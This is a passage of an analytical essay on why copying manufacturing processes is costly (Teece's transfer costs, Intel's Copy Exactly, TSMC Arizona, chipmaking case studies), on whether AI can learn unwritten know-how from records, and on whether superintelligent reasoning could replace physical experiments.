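Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured what companies spent to move a manufacturing technology to a plant in another country. Teece counted the cost of passing on and absorbing knowledge about matters such as operating methods, quality control and manufacturing procedures, but left out machines, blueprints and technical specifications. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, reports that across 26 projects this cost averaged 19 percent of the project total and ranged from 2 to 59 percent. Von Hippel cites the study as one in which both sides co-operated fully, so secrecy doesn't explain the cost.

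Kogut and Zander (2003), in *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation*, put the number of projects at 27 and add that the cost fell each time a company transferred the same technology again. The cost also depended on the technology's age and on how many firms used something similar. Kogut and Zander suggest that older technologies are cheaper to transfer because people have written down more of the knowledge.

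But the users of an older technology have also had longer to discover its unexpected problems. On the first transfer, engineers may find that the process is sensitive to the local water, and by the third they test the water before they start. The cost of transfer falls whether they have become better at teaching the process or have fewer facts left to discover. Teece's percentages are therefore stronger evidence that copying is expensive than that know-how accounts for all of the expense.

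Another of Teece's papers, *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, compares new and established technologies more directly. It uses 20 international projects to estimate how much more a company pays to finish a plant sooner. The cost rose by a larger percentage when nobody had used the technology commercially before. For example, finishing 10 percent sooner might add 10 percent to the cost of a familiar plant but 20 percent to the cost of a first-of-a-kind one. This would make sense if new technologies need successive rounds of experiments, because a company can hire more instructors to teach a known process faster, but it can't plan a second round of experiments until it has the results of the first. However, the percentage increase was also larger for big projects and big firms, and 20 projects are too few to separate these effects with much confidence.

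### Moving chip processes out of the development plant

A chipmaker usually works out a new process in a development plant and then moves it to a plant that makes chips in volume. Hatch and Mowery, in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that companies effectively lose some of their knowledge in the move, even though the same company owns both plants and employs everyone involved. This happens because part of what engineers learn applies only to the plant where they learned it.

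Suppose a furnace in the development plant runs three degrees hotter than its display, and its engineers have found that 900 degrees is the best setting. The new plant's furnace is accurate, so it should be set to 903. An operator who has learned everything the first plant's staff know will still set it to 900 and make worse chips. The right setting for the new furnace is unknown until someone finds it by experiment.

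Hatch and Mowery found that new processes did better when the development plant was close to the manufacturing plant and when both had the same equipment. Being close presumably helps people visit each other and pass on know-how. With the same equipment, more of the facts learned in one plant hold in the other. These explanations overlap a little, since nearby plants may share a climate, and operators who move between identical machines can keep their habits.

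In *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996) called the difficulties of introducing a new chip process "nearly as forbidding" as those of moving a mature one between a company's plants. They made this judgement in passing and didn't measure the difficulty, but it implies that moving a process is slightly harder. That would be surprising if moving one only meant teaching willing colleagues.

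### Copy Exactly

Intel adopted Copy Exactly around 1991 to avoid relearning a process in each new plant. The new plant must use the same equipment and recipe as the development plant. Terwiesch and Xu cite an Intel director who observed that engineers want to change a recipe most during the production ramp. Under Copy Exactly, they have to wait until the plant is producing high yields at high volume.

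The economist David Mowery explained the reasoning at a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). Chipmakers did not fully understand their processes, so they did not know which details were safe to change. Intel therefore copied everything, including the lengths of pipes and the positions of machines. Mowery called this pre-scientific and compared chipmaking to the chemical industry of the 1940s and 1950s, before computer simulation reduced its reliance on pilot plants.

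Copying everything can transfer information that no person has. If the length of a pipe affects the yield and nobody has noticed, as with the impurity in Fogbank, interviewing the staff won't reveal the effect, but a plant with the same pipe will still work. A successful copy doesn't prove that the old plant's staff knew everything the new plant needed, because some of the information may have been only in the building and the machines.

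Terwiesch and Xu compare two of Intel's ramps. Intel's last ramp without Copy Exactly was for chips with 1.0-micron features, and yields fell when production moved out of the development plant. Intel used Copy Exactly for a later generation with 0.5-micron features, and the new plant's yields continued along the development plant's curve. This suggests that Copy Exactly helped, but Intel had presumably learned other things between the two generations. The comparison also relies on Intel's own account, and the Intel Foundation helped pay for the research.

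An equipment seller complained that Copy Exactly left Intel using some of the oldest machines in the business, because each new plant had to match one that was already running. Most of Intel's competitors knew about the method but preferred to change their processes more freely while increasing production.

Terwiesch and Xu built their mathematical model to find out when freezing the recipe makes sense. In simplified notation, a plant's knowledge *k* at time *t* is

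*k*(*t*) = *k*(0) + *a* × *L*(*t*) − *b* × *C*(*t*)

where *k*(0) is what the staff know at the start, *L* is all the effort they have put into learning so far, and *C* is the total amount by which they have changed the recipe. The number *a* represents how easy the process is to learn, and *b* how much each change disrupts what the staff have learned. More knowledge raises the yield, but by less and less as the yield approaches 100 percent. Changing the recipe lowers the later cost of each unit.

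To see why starting knowledge matters, suppose a plant with *k* units of knowledge has a yield of 1 − *e*<sup>−*k*</sup>, and a change makes 0.3 units irrelevant. The yield of a plant with 2 units would fall from 86 to 82 percent. The yield of a plant with only 0.5 units would fall from 39 to 18 percent, a loss of more than half its good output. Both plants can relearn the 0.3 units with the same effort, but the inexperienced plant loses far more output in the meantime.

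In one of Terwiesch and Xu's numerical examples, a plant that starts with little enough knowledge of its process profits most by making no changes for the first two periods and investing heavily in learning. Keeping the process unchanged also pays when it is hard to learn, when small changes disrupt it badly, when the product will sell for only a short time, or when demand grows steeply. It can pay even if the changes themselves cost nothing. A plant that already understands its process well should begin changing it sooner.

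The model covers only one plant. A company with several identical plants has another reason to copy exactly, since a fix that works in one should work in the others.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple and many others, is running one of the largest current transfers. It announced in 2020 that it would build in the United States. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that by July 2026 the first Arizona plant was increasing production of 4-nanometre chips (the nanometre figure names a generation of the technology) and contributing to profits. In December, AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) gave that 100 million figure for Apple alone.

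TSMC already makes 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan and plans to make them at its second Arizona plant too. It planned to start installing equipment there in the last quarter of 2026, and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the target for volume production. If TSMC keeps to this schedule, volume production will begin 6 to 15 months after installation starts.

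These dates are only weak evidence about know-how. Much of the time since 2020 went into construction, which would have taken just as long if every new employee had arrived fully trained. *Rebuilding the American edge* (Cheng, 2026) lists restoring long-lost technical expertise among the project's difficulties, but that doesn't show how much of the delay it caused. The supply to Apple doesn't reveal the yield either, because a plant that wastes more chips can make up for it by starting more. A better test would compare yields in Arizona and Taiwan at the same stage of production and count the experienced engineers the new plant had borrowed.

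### A memory process with almost every step new

Appleyard and colleagues studied an experienced chipmaker's first attempt at a process for a new memory chip in the 1990s. They call the company Supreme Technologies, a made-up name. The process had more than 100 steps, and about 90 percent of them were new, compared with 50 to 55 percent in a typical new process.

Several of the new steps had never been used in volume production. The hardest were in etching, which removes material from the silicon wafer to form the circuit. They needed temperatures, chemicals and machine modifications that existing equipment could not provide, so Supreme had to develop the equipment with a supplier. No veteran could have told the engineers how these steps would behave at that scale, so they could only find out by experiment.

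Supreme expected to have the process running in its development plant after two years. After 18 months it reorganized the development team and kept only one original member. The new team needed another 18 months to reach its yield targets, so the project finished about a year late.

The development team blamed part of the delay on slow experiments. The plant had only one each of several critical machines, so tests had to queue. Finished chips went abroad for packaging before some reliability tests, and the packaging plant gave these small batches low priority. In the third year, senior managers also told the development plant to make chips for sale, which took up more of its capacity.

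Supreme made mistakes that had little to do with the need for new facts. Well into the second year, it still hadn't settled the design of the memory cells the process was meant to make. Less than six months before the transfer began, it also switched the receiving plant to one that used wafers of a different diameter. Its managers later admitted that they should have first tried a smaller version of an existing chip, with fewer new steps. The case therefore shows that the need for new facts can delay an experienced company, but not how much of the extra year it caused.

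### Keeping most of the process the same

The same study followed a more cautious company, which it called Multiplex Electronics. Multiplex tried to reuse at least 70 percent of its steps and equipment from one process to the next. It made each all-new product with an older process, and introduced a substantially new process only for a smaller version of that product. If the smaller chips failed, the engineers could concentrate on the process because they already knew that the basic design worked.

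Reusing steps removes less uncertainty than the number of reused steps suggests, because steps affect one another. A process with 100 steps has 4,950 pairs of steps. If 70 of the steps are old, the company has already run 2,415 of those pairs together, but the other 2,535, just over half, include at least one new step. Most pairs probably don't interact in any important way, but the engineers can't be sure which do. Appleyard and colleagues found that even adding familiar groups of steps, called modules, to a new process often gave unexpected results. A manager told them that with unfamiliar modules, "Every new module will have at least one major problem to solve."

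Multiplex developed each process in a plant built for it, increased production there, and later moved the process to a larger plant. The staff wrote down the complete specifications in a large binder, with a section on patterns of failure. Even so, Multiplex brought engineers and technicians from the larger plant to the first one for six months to a year to help increase production. It evidently thought they needed to learn things they could not learn from the binder.

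The receiving plant could change a process step only if it had compelling data. But Multiplex let some specifications differ between plants because they were at different altitudes and temperatures. It therefore still needed some facts about each new site, despite its commitment to copying.

### How far the comparison goes

The available times suggest that a first attempt takes longer than a copy, but they measure different things.

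| Case | What the company already had | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme's new memory process | Experience with memory chips, but only about 10 percent of the steps | Start of the project to a working process in the development plant | About 3 years |
| Multiplex's move to a larger plant | A complete process in a smaller plant | How long the larger plant's staff spend at the first plant | 6 to 12 months |
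| TSMC's second Arizona plant | A process already running in Taiwan | First equipment to volume production, as planned | 6 to 15 months |

Supreme's process was unusually difficult, and its supplier had to develop new equipment, while TSMC can order machines it has used before. Multiplex spent heavily on a plant for each new process, which gave its engineers more room to experiment. By the time Multiplex transferred a process, its first plant was making up to seven times as many wafers a week as Supreme's development plant.

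Low early yields may partly reflect a company's choice to start production sooner. Appleyard and colleagues calculated what late entry and poor yields cost the makers of one generation of memory chip. They assumed that a wafer cost $1,000 to process, or about $15 per chip if none were defective. Because of its poor yields, one early producer spent almost $14 more on each good chip than the producer with the best yields. But prices fell so fast that firms generally lost more by being late than by having poor yields.

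Firms also choose what to disclose. Appleyard and colleagues had to use invented names, and the date for TSMC's second plant is a target.

Comparing chip processes with one another avoids some of these problems. Appleyard and colleagues found that processes with a larger share of new steps took longer to develop. In memory chips, engineers did most of the critical problem-solving on the first product of each generation and had less trouble with later, smaller versions. New processes also had more defects caused by steps going outside their physical limits, as opposed to defects caused by stray particles. The researchers attribute this to engineers not yet understanding the settings. Plants reduced such defects faster when they assigned more engineers to experiments. These findings support the view that new facts are the main obstacle when an experienced chipmaker starts a new process.

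Other results from the same research complicate this view. Plants that began a process with many defects found it very hard to catch up with those that began with few, especially for the most advanced chips. In the memory-chip calculation, some cost differences remained after three years. The researchers suggest that knowledge takes time to spread between competitors through job changes and technical journals. So a struggling plant may lack unwritten know-how that a rival already has, although the rival's process may differ enough that its solutions wouldn't help.

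The case that know-how is the main obstacle to copying a process is weaker. Teece's costs and the long stays of Multiplex's staff suggest that teaching takes a lot of money and time. But chipmakers also spend heavily to install identical equipment, which would make little sense if a new plant lacked only trained people. Copying seems to depend more on new facts when the two plants differ more. Von Hippel and Tyre's two machines were an extreme example because they went from a laboratory to a working factory.

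A company can often limit these differences by buying the same machines and keeping the recipe unchanged, and the remaining work is then mostly teaching. It has less control over them when the product is new, even if the company reuses most of its process steps, as Multiplex did.

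## Whether AI can pick up unwritten know-how from data

When a company copies a plant, much of the cost goes to teaching the new staff, because the old staff know a lot that no document contains. An AI system could do some of that teaching if it had learned from records of the old staff at work. For decades, computers largely couldn't acquire skills that experts couldn't put into words, because programmers had to write out every rule. Machine learning works from examples instead, so nobody has to state the rules.

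### Learning from examples

English speakers vibrate their vocal cords for the "th" in "this" but not in "thing". Smith gives this as an example of knowing how, since few speakers realise that they make the distinction. A speech program trained on enough recordings makes it too. The program begins as a formula full of random numbers that turns letters into sounds. After each attempt, the training procedure compares the result with a recording of a person and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. Nobody has to explain the rule, because the recordings contain examples of it.

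An expert's inability to explain a skill therefore doesn't prevent AI from learning it, as long as the expert's work leaves a usable record. A sound recording contains nearly everything a listener would hear, but factory records are often much less complete. Suppose an operator slows a coating line whenever the edge of the foil looks too wet, which happens on one roll in ten. If the plant logs the speed but not the look of the foil, a model trained on the log can learn how often operators slow down, but not for which rolls. Logging more rolls wouldn't help, but recording the edge with a camera might.

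A useful trace also records how the work turned out, because otherwise the model will copy average practice along with the best. There must also be enough examples to show which habits help. If a habit raises the share of good jobs from 70 to 80 percent, the expected difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 150 jobs with the habit and 150 without it. A large call centre handles that many customers in a morning, but a plant that makes one batch a day needs about ten months, and during a production ramp the recipe will probably have changed by then.

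### Customer support

Some of the best evidence that AI can pass on know-how comes from office work, where the records are unusually good. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied technical-support agents who used typed chat to answer questions from small American businesses. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what was wrong. The company had the full text of each chat and data on how it went. It also assigned customers to whichever agent was free, so an agent's skill didn't affect how hard their problems were. In a machine shop, by contrast, the best machinist may get the hardest jobs and so have the most scrap on record.

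The AI tool was based on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The tool's developers trained the model further on past chats labelled with their outcomes, giving extra weight to chats by top performers. The tool suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with agents who didn't. Their data covered 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got the tool.

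With the tool, agents solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and did slightly worse on quality. New agents who had the tool from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool spread the practices of the best agents, who therefore had little to learn from it. Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones. When the tool broke down, agents who had used it for a few months and usually followed its suggestions still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Breakdowns were rare, so this estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that the agents had learned from the tool.

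Some of the gain may have come from two other benefits of the tool, which the study doesn't fully separate from the spread of unwritten know-how. The tool linked to the company's technical documents, which helped agents find knowledge that was already written down. It also improved the English of the agents, many of whom worked in the Philippines.

In a later experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, AI assistance made customer-service agents respond faster but did not make them better at resolving customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of top performers (*Generative AI in Action*, 2026). The American chats were long and technical, so novices there may have had more to learn.

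The support tool learned enough from old chats to be useful in new ones. This is hard to reconcile with Smith's 2024 argument that no statistical model could capture human conversation because past conversations aren't representative of future ones. People still had to judge the tool's output, and agents followed only 38 percent of its suggestions on average. It made no suggestions on topics with too few examples.

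The tool helped most with moderately rare problems, which agents hadn't met often enough to master but which appeared in the training data often enough for the tool to learn from. Factories might benefit in the same way. A fault that each plant sees once a year occurs about once a week across 50 plants, so a model trained on all their records could learn far more about it than any one plant's staff.

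### Planning how to machine a part

Machining produces far less text than customer support. In April 2025, Karvonen, an AI researcher who had machined prototype parts for rocket engines, asked leading language models to plan how to make a small brass part on a lathe and a milling machine. All the models failed at the job, which Karvonen considered routine for most machinists (Karvonen 2025, *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*).

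Most of the models couldn't even describe the part correctly from its picture. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the features in about one attempt out of four, but its plans still didn't work. It typically proposed clamping one end of the part in a block, cutting some features, and then turning the block to drill a hole in a spot the block still covered.

Gemini also overlooked the part's shape. The part was more than ten times as long as it was wide, so it would bend or vibrate under the cutting tool. Karvonen knew to start with a bar four times as thick as the finished part and cut it to the final diameter in one deep pass, so that the uncut metal would support the part. Textbooks usually recommend several light passes, and machinists learn the deep cut from mentors.

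Karvonen blamed the failures mainly on missing data, because machinists rarely write down such details. This explains the deep cut well, but the clamping mistake less well. Anyone who can picture the part in the block can see that the block is in the way, so the model failed to infer a fact that was already implied. Better spatial reasoning could fix this mistake without new information from machinists. Karvonen's article explains the problem with the deep cut, so that knowledge is now written down and later models can learn it.

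Newer models have done somewhat better on similar tasks. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy, a mechanical engineer, gave several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, drawings of two parts to make on a lathe and scored each plan on 30 to 50 points. The models sometimes planned the simpler part correctly but never the harder one. They always rejected a bar that was long enough for the part but left too little to grip. They sometimes left out support for the part's free end but included it correctly in other attempts, so these lapses look more like unreliability than missing know-how.

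AI models now have much less trouble reading drawings, which most models failed to do in Karvonen's test. *BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 on BenchCAD with software tools, compared with 0.444 for Fable 5.1. The test includes rebuilding parts from engineering drawings.

*MillBill* (2026) tested late-2026 models on the machining itself, though only in simulation. The researchers gave AI agents exact computer models of 100 parts and had them write the code that drives a milling machine. A simulator then measured how much of each part's surface came out within 0.1 millimetres of the design. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 94.3 percent, and one using Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 83.0 percent. The researchers' own system, in which a smaller language model chooses the operations and ordinary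 software calculates the cutter's path, reached 97.4 percent.

That system got 97.0 percent of the surface within tolerance even without the language model, though such a part may still be scrap. Its standard plan came from rules of normal shop practice and a formula for cutting forces, so most of the knowledge it needed was already in writing. The simulator also ignored clamping, vibration and the bending of tools, which are close to what Gemini got wrong in 2025. The scores therefore show that AI can now do much of the geometry, but not whether it has learned what machinists know about holding a slender part still.

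### Novices in a laboratory

A factory might instead use AI to coach beginners while they do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested something similar with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked on a series of biology tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions, without human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading language models of mid-2025.

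Four people with language models completed the core tasks, and so did five people without them. The group with models made more partial progress, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with a useful benefit, a small harm or no effect.

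The gains look much larger on tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, language models could plausibly be better at supplying facts and plans than at teaching people to work with their hands.

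Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show things that are hard to describe in text, such as how the ring of grease on the sapphire crystal should look. But the trial tested how well existing models could help beginners, who mostly had to describe their difficulties in words or upload a picture. It did not test whether AI could learn from an expert at the bench.

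These results may already be out of date. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts on such trials, who pointed out that the models keep changing and people get better at using them.

### Video, machine records and robots

If video helps human novices, it may help AI too. A company could film its skilled workers and train a model to predict what they do next. Film might have solved part of the sapphire problem, since comparing footage from the Moscow and Glasgow laboratories would have shown that the Russians used much shorter threads. Someone would still have had to find out which visible differences mattered.

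Video doesn't record what a worker feels by touch. A machinist's fingertip can detect a step of a thousandth of an inch (about 0.025 millimetres), which ordinary video wouldn't show. Force sensors, microphones and instrumented gloves could capture more, but somebody has to decide in advance what to measure.

Andy suspects that old hard drives in machine shops hold very valuable training data, in the form of drawings paired with the code machinists wrote to make the parts. A model trained on enough of these pairs could learn which tools and sequences machinists choose for a given shape, even if they never explained their choices. But a saved program may leave out the machinist's last corrections. If the machinist turned a knob to slow the cutter whenever it began to squeal, the program still contains the original speed. The drives may also hold only the version that worked, so a model couldn't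 learn from the failed versions what to avoid.

Robots need a more complete record, because they have to carry out the movements themselves. In a common method, a person steers the robot's arm through a task while a computer records the camera images and the arm's positions. A model then learns to predict the next movement from the images. Human movements don't have to be translated into the robot's, because the demonstration uses the robot's own body. But the person steering may not feel what the arm touches, and so may do the task worse than by hand.

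Small errors also add up over a long task. If a robot gets each of 50 steps right 99 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, it completes the task only about 61 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds about 95 percent of the time. A mistake can also leave the robot in a position that never occurred in the demonstrations, so trainers need to include examples of recovering from errors or let the robot practise. Practice uses time and materials, although the robot is learning a skill that people already have.

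A factory can sometimes avoid the need for unwritten skill by changing the task. The Glasgow physicists had to learn to judge a smear of grease by eye, but a fine syringe could perhaps have delivered the same amount every time. Boeing similarly replaced its craftsmen's skill with better tooling. An AI system that recognised which part of a skill mattered could suggest a machine to do it without learning the skill itself, though engineers would still need to test the machine.

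### Asking the people who do the work

Some know-how is not recorded anywhere but is easy to put into words. The operators in von Hippel and Tyre's study knew that some circuit boards were yellow, and would have said so if anyone had asked. An AI system could ask far more questions than a busy engineer. At one minute each, 1,000 questions about a factory and its materials would take about 17 hours of the operators' time, which a company could spread over several weeks and several people.

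The answers would be more useful if the system already had some information about the new machine. If it had been told that the machine used a camera, for example, it could start with questions about colour, shine and lighting. It could also show operators a film of their own work and prompt them to explain why they paused or changed a setting. People often find it easier to explain a particular action than a skill in general.

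People's explanations of what they do may be wrong. The TEA laser developer who had four conflicting theories of how it worked could have explained any of them fluently. An interviewer, human or machine, would need to compare what people say with what they do and with the results. Questioning also can't uncover what nobody has noticed, such as the role of the Fogbank impurity.

### Private data and mistaken habits

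Good traces are useless to a company that can't get them. Saville (2026), in *The hidden bottleneck holding back American manufacturing isn’t machines — it’s knowledge*, describes an industry in which every factory works differently and keeps its knowledge to itself. Saville runs CloudNC, which sells AI for programming machine tools, and says that hundreds of American factories already use its software. This is a seller's account, but it supports the idea that some of a machinist's judgement can become software. Saville also says the product has taken ten years so far, which suggests that the work is slow.

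A company can use AI to learn from its data without sharing them. The support tool was trained on chats from the company that used it. The language model in *MillBill* is small enough to run on a firm's own computers, so the firm doesn't have to send its designs to an outside provider. This mostly helps companies that already have experienced staff and good records. A new battery maker has no logs to learn from, and established competitors have little reason to share theirs. Unless it can buy or license a model trained on their data, it will have to hire their staff, much as it would without AI.

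Skilled people also have useless or wrong habits, and a model trained only on their work will copy those habits. Data on results can correct a habit if some people do things differently. For example, a model with records from several of the TEA laser laboratories could have learned that roughly made electrodes worked. If everyone has the same habit, the data contain no comparison, so somebody has to try something else.

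AI could reduce that variation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even the best agents followed the tool's suggestions more often over time, although the quality of their chats fell slightly. If experts stop working out their own answers, later versions of the model will have fewer new ideas to learn from. The researchers saw no sign of this during their study, but a factory relying on such a tool might want to keep some experts working without it.

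### What AI can learn now

Relational knowledge is the easiest of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge for AI to learn. People could put it into words but haven't, so language models can already get it by asking them or by reading their messages and logs. Toyota's paint results, which are scattered among emails and spreadsheets, would be a good place to start. The main obstacles are limited access and people's reluctance to talk.

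AI can learn some collective knowledge from data, which is more surprising because Collins thought nobody knew how to spell it out. The support tool picked up some of it, such as when to reassure a customer, without anyone spelling it out. A factory model might similarly learn which alarms a shift ignores, if the logs include both the alarms and the workers' responses. But customs change, so the model would need fresh data, and it would have trouble with a new team that hadn't yet developed any.

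Somatic knowledge, which is held in the body, is the hardest kind for AI to get from existing records. Written accounts leave most of it out, and the laboratory trial gives little reason to think that the language models of mid-2025 could teach it well through conversation. Robots can learn some movements from demonstrations, but someone has to record these specially, and a new tool or a softer material may require more of them. This matters less where a machine already makes the movements, as on a coating line, because the operator's skill is mostly in noticing problems and choosing settings.

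A battery maker planning a second plant could therefore record more at the first. It could film the coating line, log every manual correction with the operator's reason, and keep the results of both good and bad batches. A model trained on those records might save the new staff months of learning, as long as the second plant coats the same powder.

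## Whether reasoning can replace physical experiments

If the second plant coats a new powder instead, an AI system has no skilled worker to copy. It would have to work out how the powder behaves from chemistry, physics and data on older materials, or the plant would have to run tests.

Some writers expect that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could replace many physical experiments with reasoning. Their case requires that existing data hold far more information than people have extracted, that a superintelligence could extract it, and that it would include the facts a new process needs.

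### Getting more from the same data

The best-known argument for the first two claims is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. In the story, humans are cleverer on average than real people, and aliens send them a message by changing the brightness of one star each second. In a month and a half, the humans receive about 4.2 million bits, roughly the size of a small digital photograph, which they then analyse for years. They work out that the message is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and later pictures help them infer much of that universe's physics.

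Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what people had observed. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Yudkowsky accepted that there is a limit to what data can reveal. One new bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, and the same limit applies to a pass/fail test of a recipe. But 20 well-chosen bits could pick out one hypothesis from a million, and a photograph contains millions of bits. He therefore thought the limit was too high to matter much in practice.

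Even in the story, though, the people cannot settle everything by reasoning and need a small amount of new data. After years of work on the first picture, they are left with two rival theories and no way to choose between them. When the second picture arrives ten years later, its first 128 bits, received in about two minutes, are enough to decide.

Scientists do overlook things in existing data, as they did with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a more famous example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He writes that biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because biologists in the 1980s had found only a puzzling pattern of repeated DNA, and they didn't show by experiment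 that it was part of an immune system until 2007. A better reasoner might have guessed sooner, but some of those 25 years went into experiments that the discovery needed.

### Ways around a slow test

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that a fast-thinking AI would sometimes have to wait for results. They compare the situation to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast.

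They expect a superintelligence to find ways to shorten that last hour too. It might realise that earlier observations already contain the answer, or skip the test by building something that works whichever of its best guesses is true. Their other suggestions are all better ways of experimenting, such as finding a faster test, running many unreliable tests in parallel, combining several tests and separating the results, or building faster equipment. These could save a factory a lot of time, but they don't replace experiments with reasoning.

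Building for every possibility works when there are few of them. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers programmed GPS satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. A battery maker could likewise buy a dryer with a wide temperature range. But if the company was unsure about ten facts with two possible answers each, it would have 1,024 cases to cover. Even with an adjustable dryer, someone still has to find the right temperature.

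Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of reasoning without new data is general relativity. Astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse in 1919 and found that the Sun's gravity bent the starlight as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers already had good reason to believe the theory, because it explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. They conclude that the wait for the eclipse, which they put at eight years, didn't hold up real progress.

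The eight years seem to start in 1911, when Einstein first predicted the bending but got only about half the right value. He published the finished theory, with the correct value, in November 1915. This helps their argument, since he fixed his mistake by reasoning before anyone had measured the effect. Einstein needed few data, but they included the irregularity in Mercury's orbit, which is only about a hundredth of a degree per century and had taken astronomers generations of careful measurements to find.

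### Three objections

In *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticized the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he called thinkism. He pointed out that experiments on living things take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks. A computer can run a simulated cell much faster than a real one, but someone still has to check the simulation against real cells, which develop at their normal speed. Likewise, a simulation of a battery that has to last eight years must be checked against real batteries as they age.

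Kelly went further, writing that even physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. That is probably too strong, since they might find something in old collider data that others missed. His argument is more convincing about the time experiments take than about how much can be learned from existing data.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, replies to the falling-apple argument by pointing out that two apples falling side by side speed up together and show no sign of attracting each other. By titotal's estimate, the pull between them is about two trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple ten billion times as hard. More video wouldn't necessarily help, because moving air could also push the apples together. Henry Cavendish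 needed a 160-kilogram ball and a very sensitive balance, in a case that kept out the wind, to measure such a small force.

The general point is that observations have to suit the question, which often takes equipment built for the purpose. The essay also includes pictures of an apple and of grass for readers to study. At the end, titotal reveals that both were computer-generated, by programs that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

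A commenter replied that general relativity might be the simpler theory when written out from first principles, even though it is harder to calculate with. The reply has some merit, because one of titotal's own alternative explanations for the falling apple is that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, which is close to the idea that led Einstein to his theory. A superintelligence might well think of relativity, and Yudkowsky had claimed little more than that. But engineers with a cracked coating can usually think of several plausible causes and need to know which one is right.

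The third objection is that the relevant data often don't exist. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that AI systems could become good at everything just by improving themselves inside a data centre. Reed argues that for most tasks there is plenty of writing about the task but no record of anyone doing it. Learning 1,000 times as much from each piece of data wouldn't help an AI where there is no data. The AI also couldn't simulate the missing information, because some of it comes into existence only when people in a market respond to a product.

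Some of what Reed describes is unwritten know-how, which AI could learn if somebody recorded skilled people at work. The market responses are more like facts that only new experiments can supply. But Reed was writing about AI skills and businesses, and the argument is weaker for a physical process because chemists have good theories of how powders and solvents behave, while nobody has equations for what customers will want. A new sodium-ion powder also resembles older ones, so some relevant data almost always exists.

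### What limits intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei takes a position between these two sides. He suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, much as an economist might ask how much an extra pilot helps an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems that are too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

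A new battery plant could still need physical experiments because its cells age slowly, nobody has measured its powder, and regulators may want safety tests that no argument can replace. Even when the physics is well understood, it can be too complex to compute exactly. To store the full quantum state of the 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, on a grid with only ten points in each direction, a computer would need 1,000<sup>28</sup>, or 10<sup>84</sup>, numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead, which are often good but not always accurate enough.

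Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that for some systems nobody, human or AI, can predict the outcome without working through about as many steps as the system itself. If a faithful simulation of a drying coating takes a week and the dryer takes five minutes, it is faster to run the dryer.

Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back a great deal at first. Over time, he expects it to find ways around all but the laws of physics, such as laboratory methods that replace slow animal tests. This seems right for an industry over ten or twenty years, but it helps less with a single production ramp. If a product will sell for less than a year, the plant can't wait three years for a better instrument, although a later plant might benefit from it.

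### General laws and particular factories

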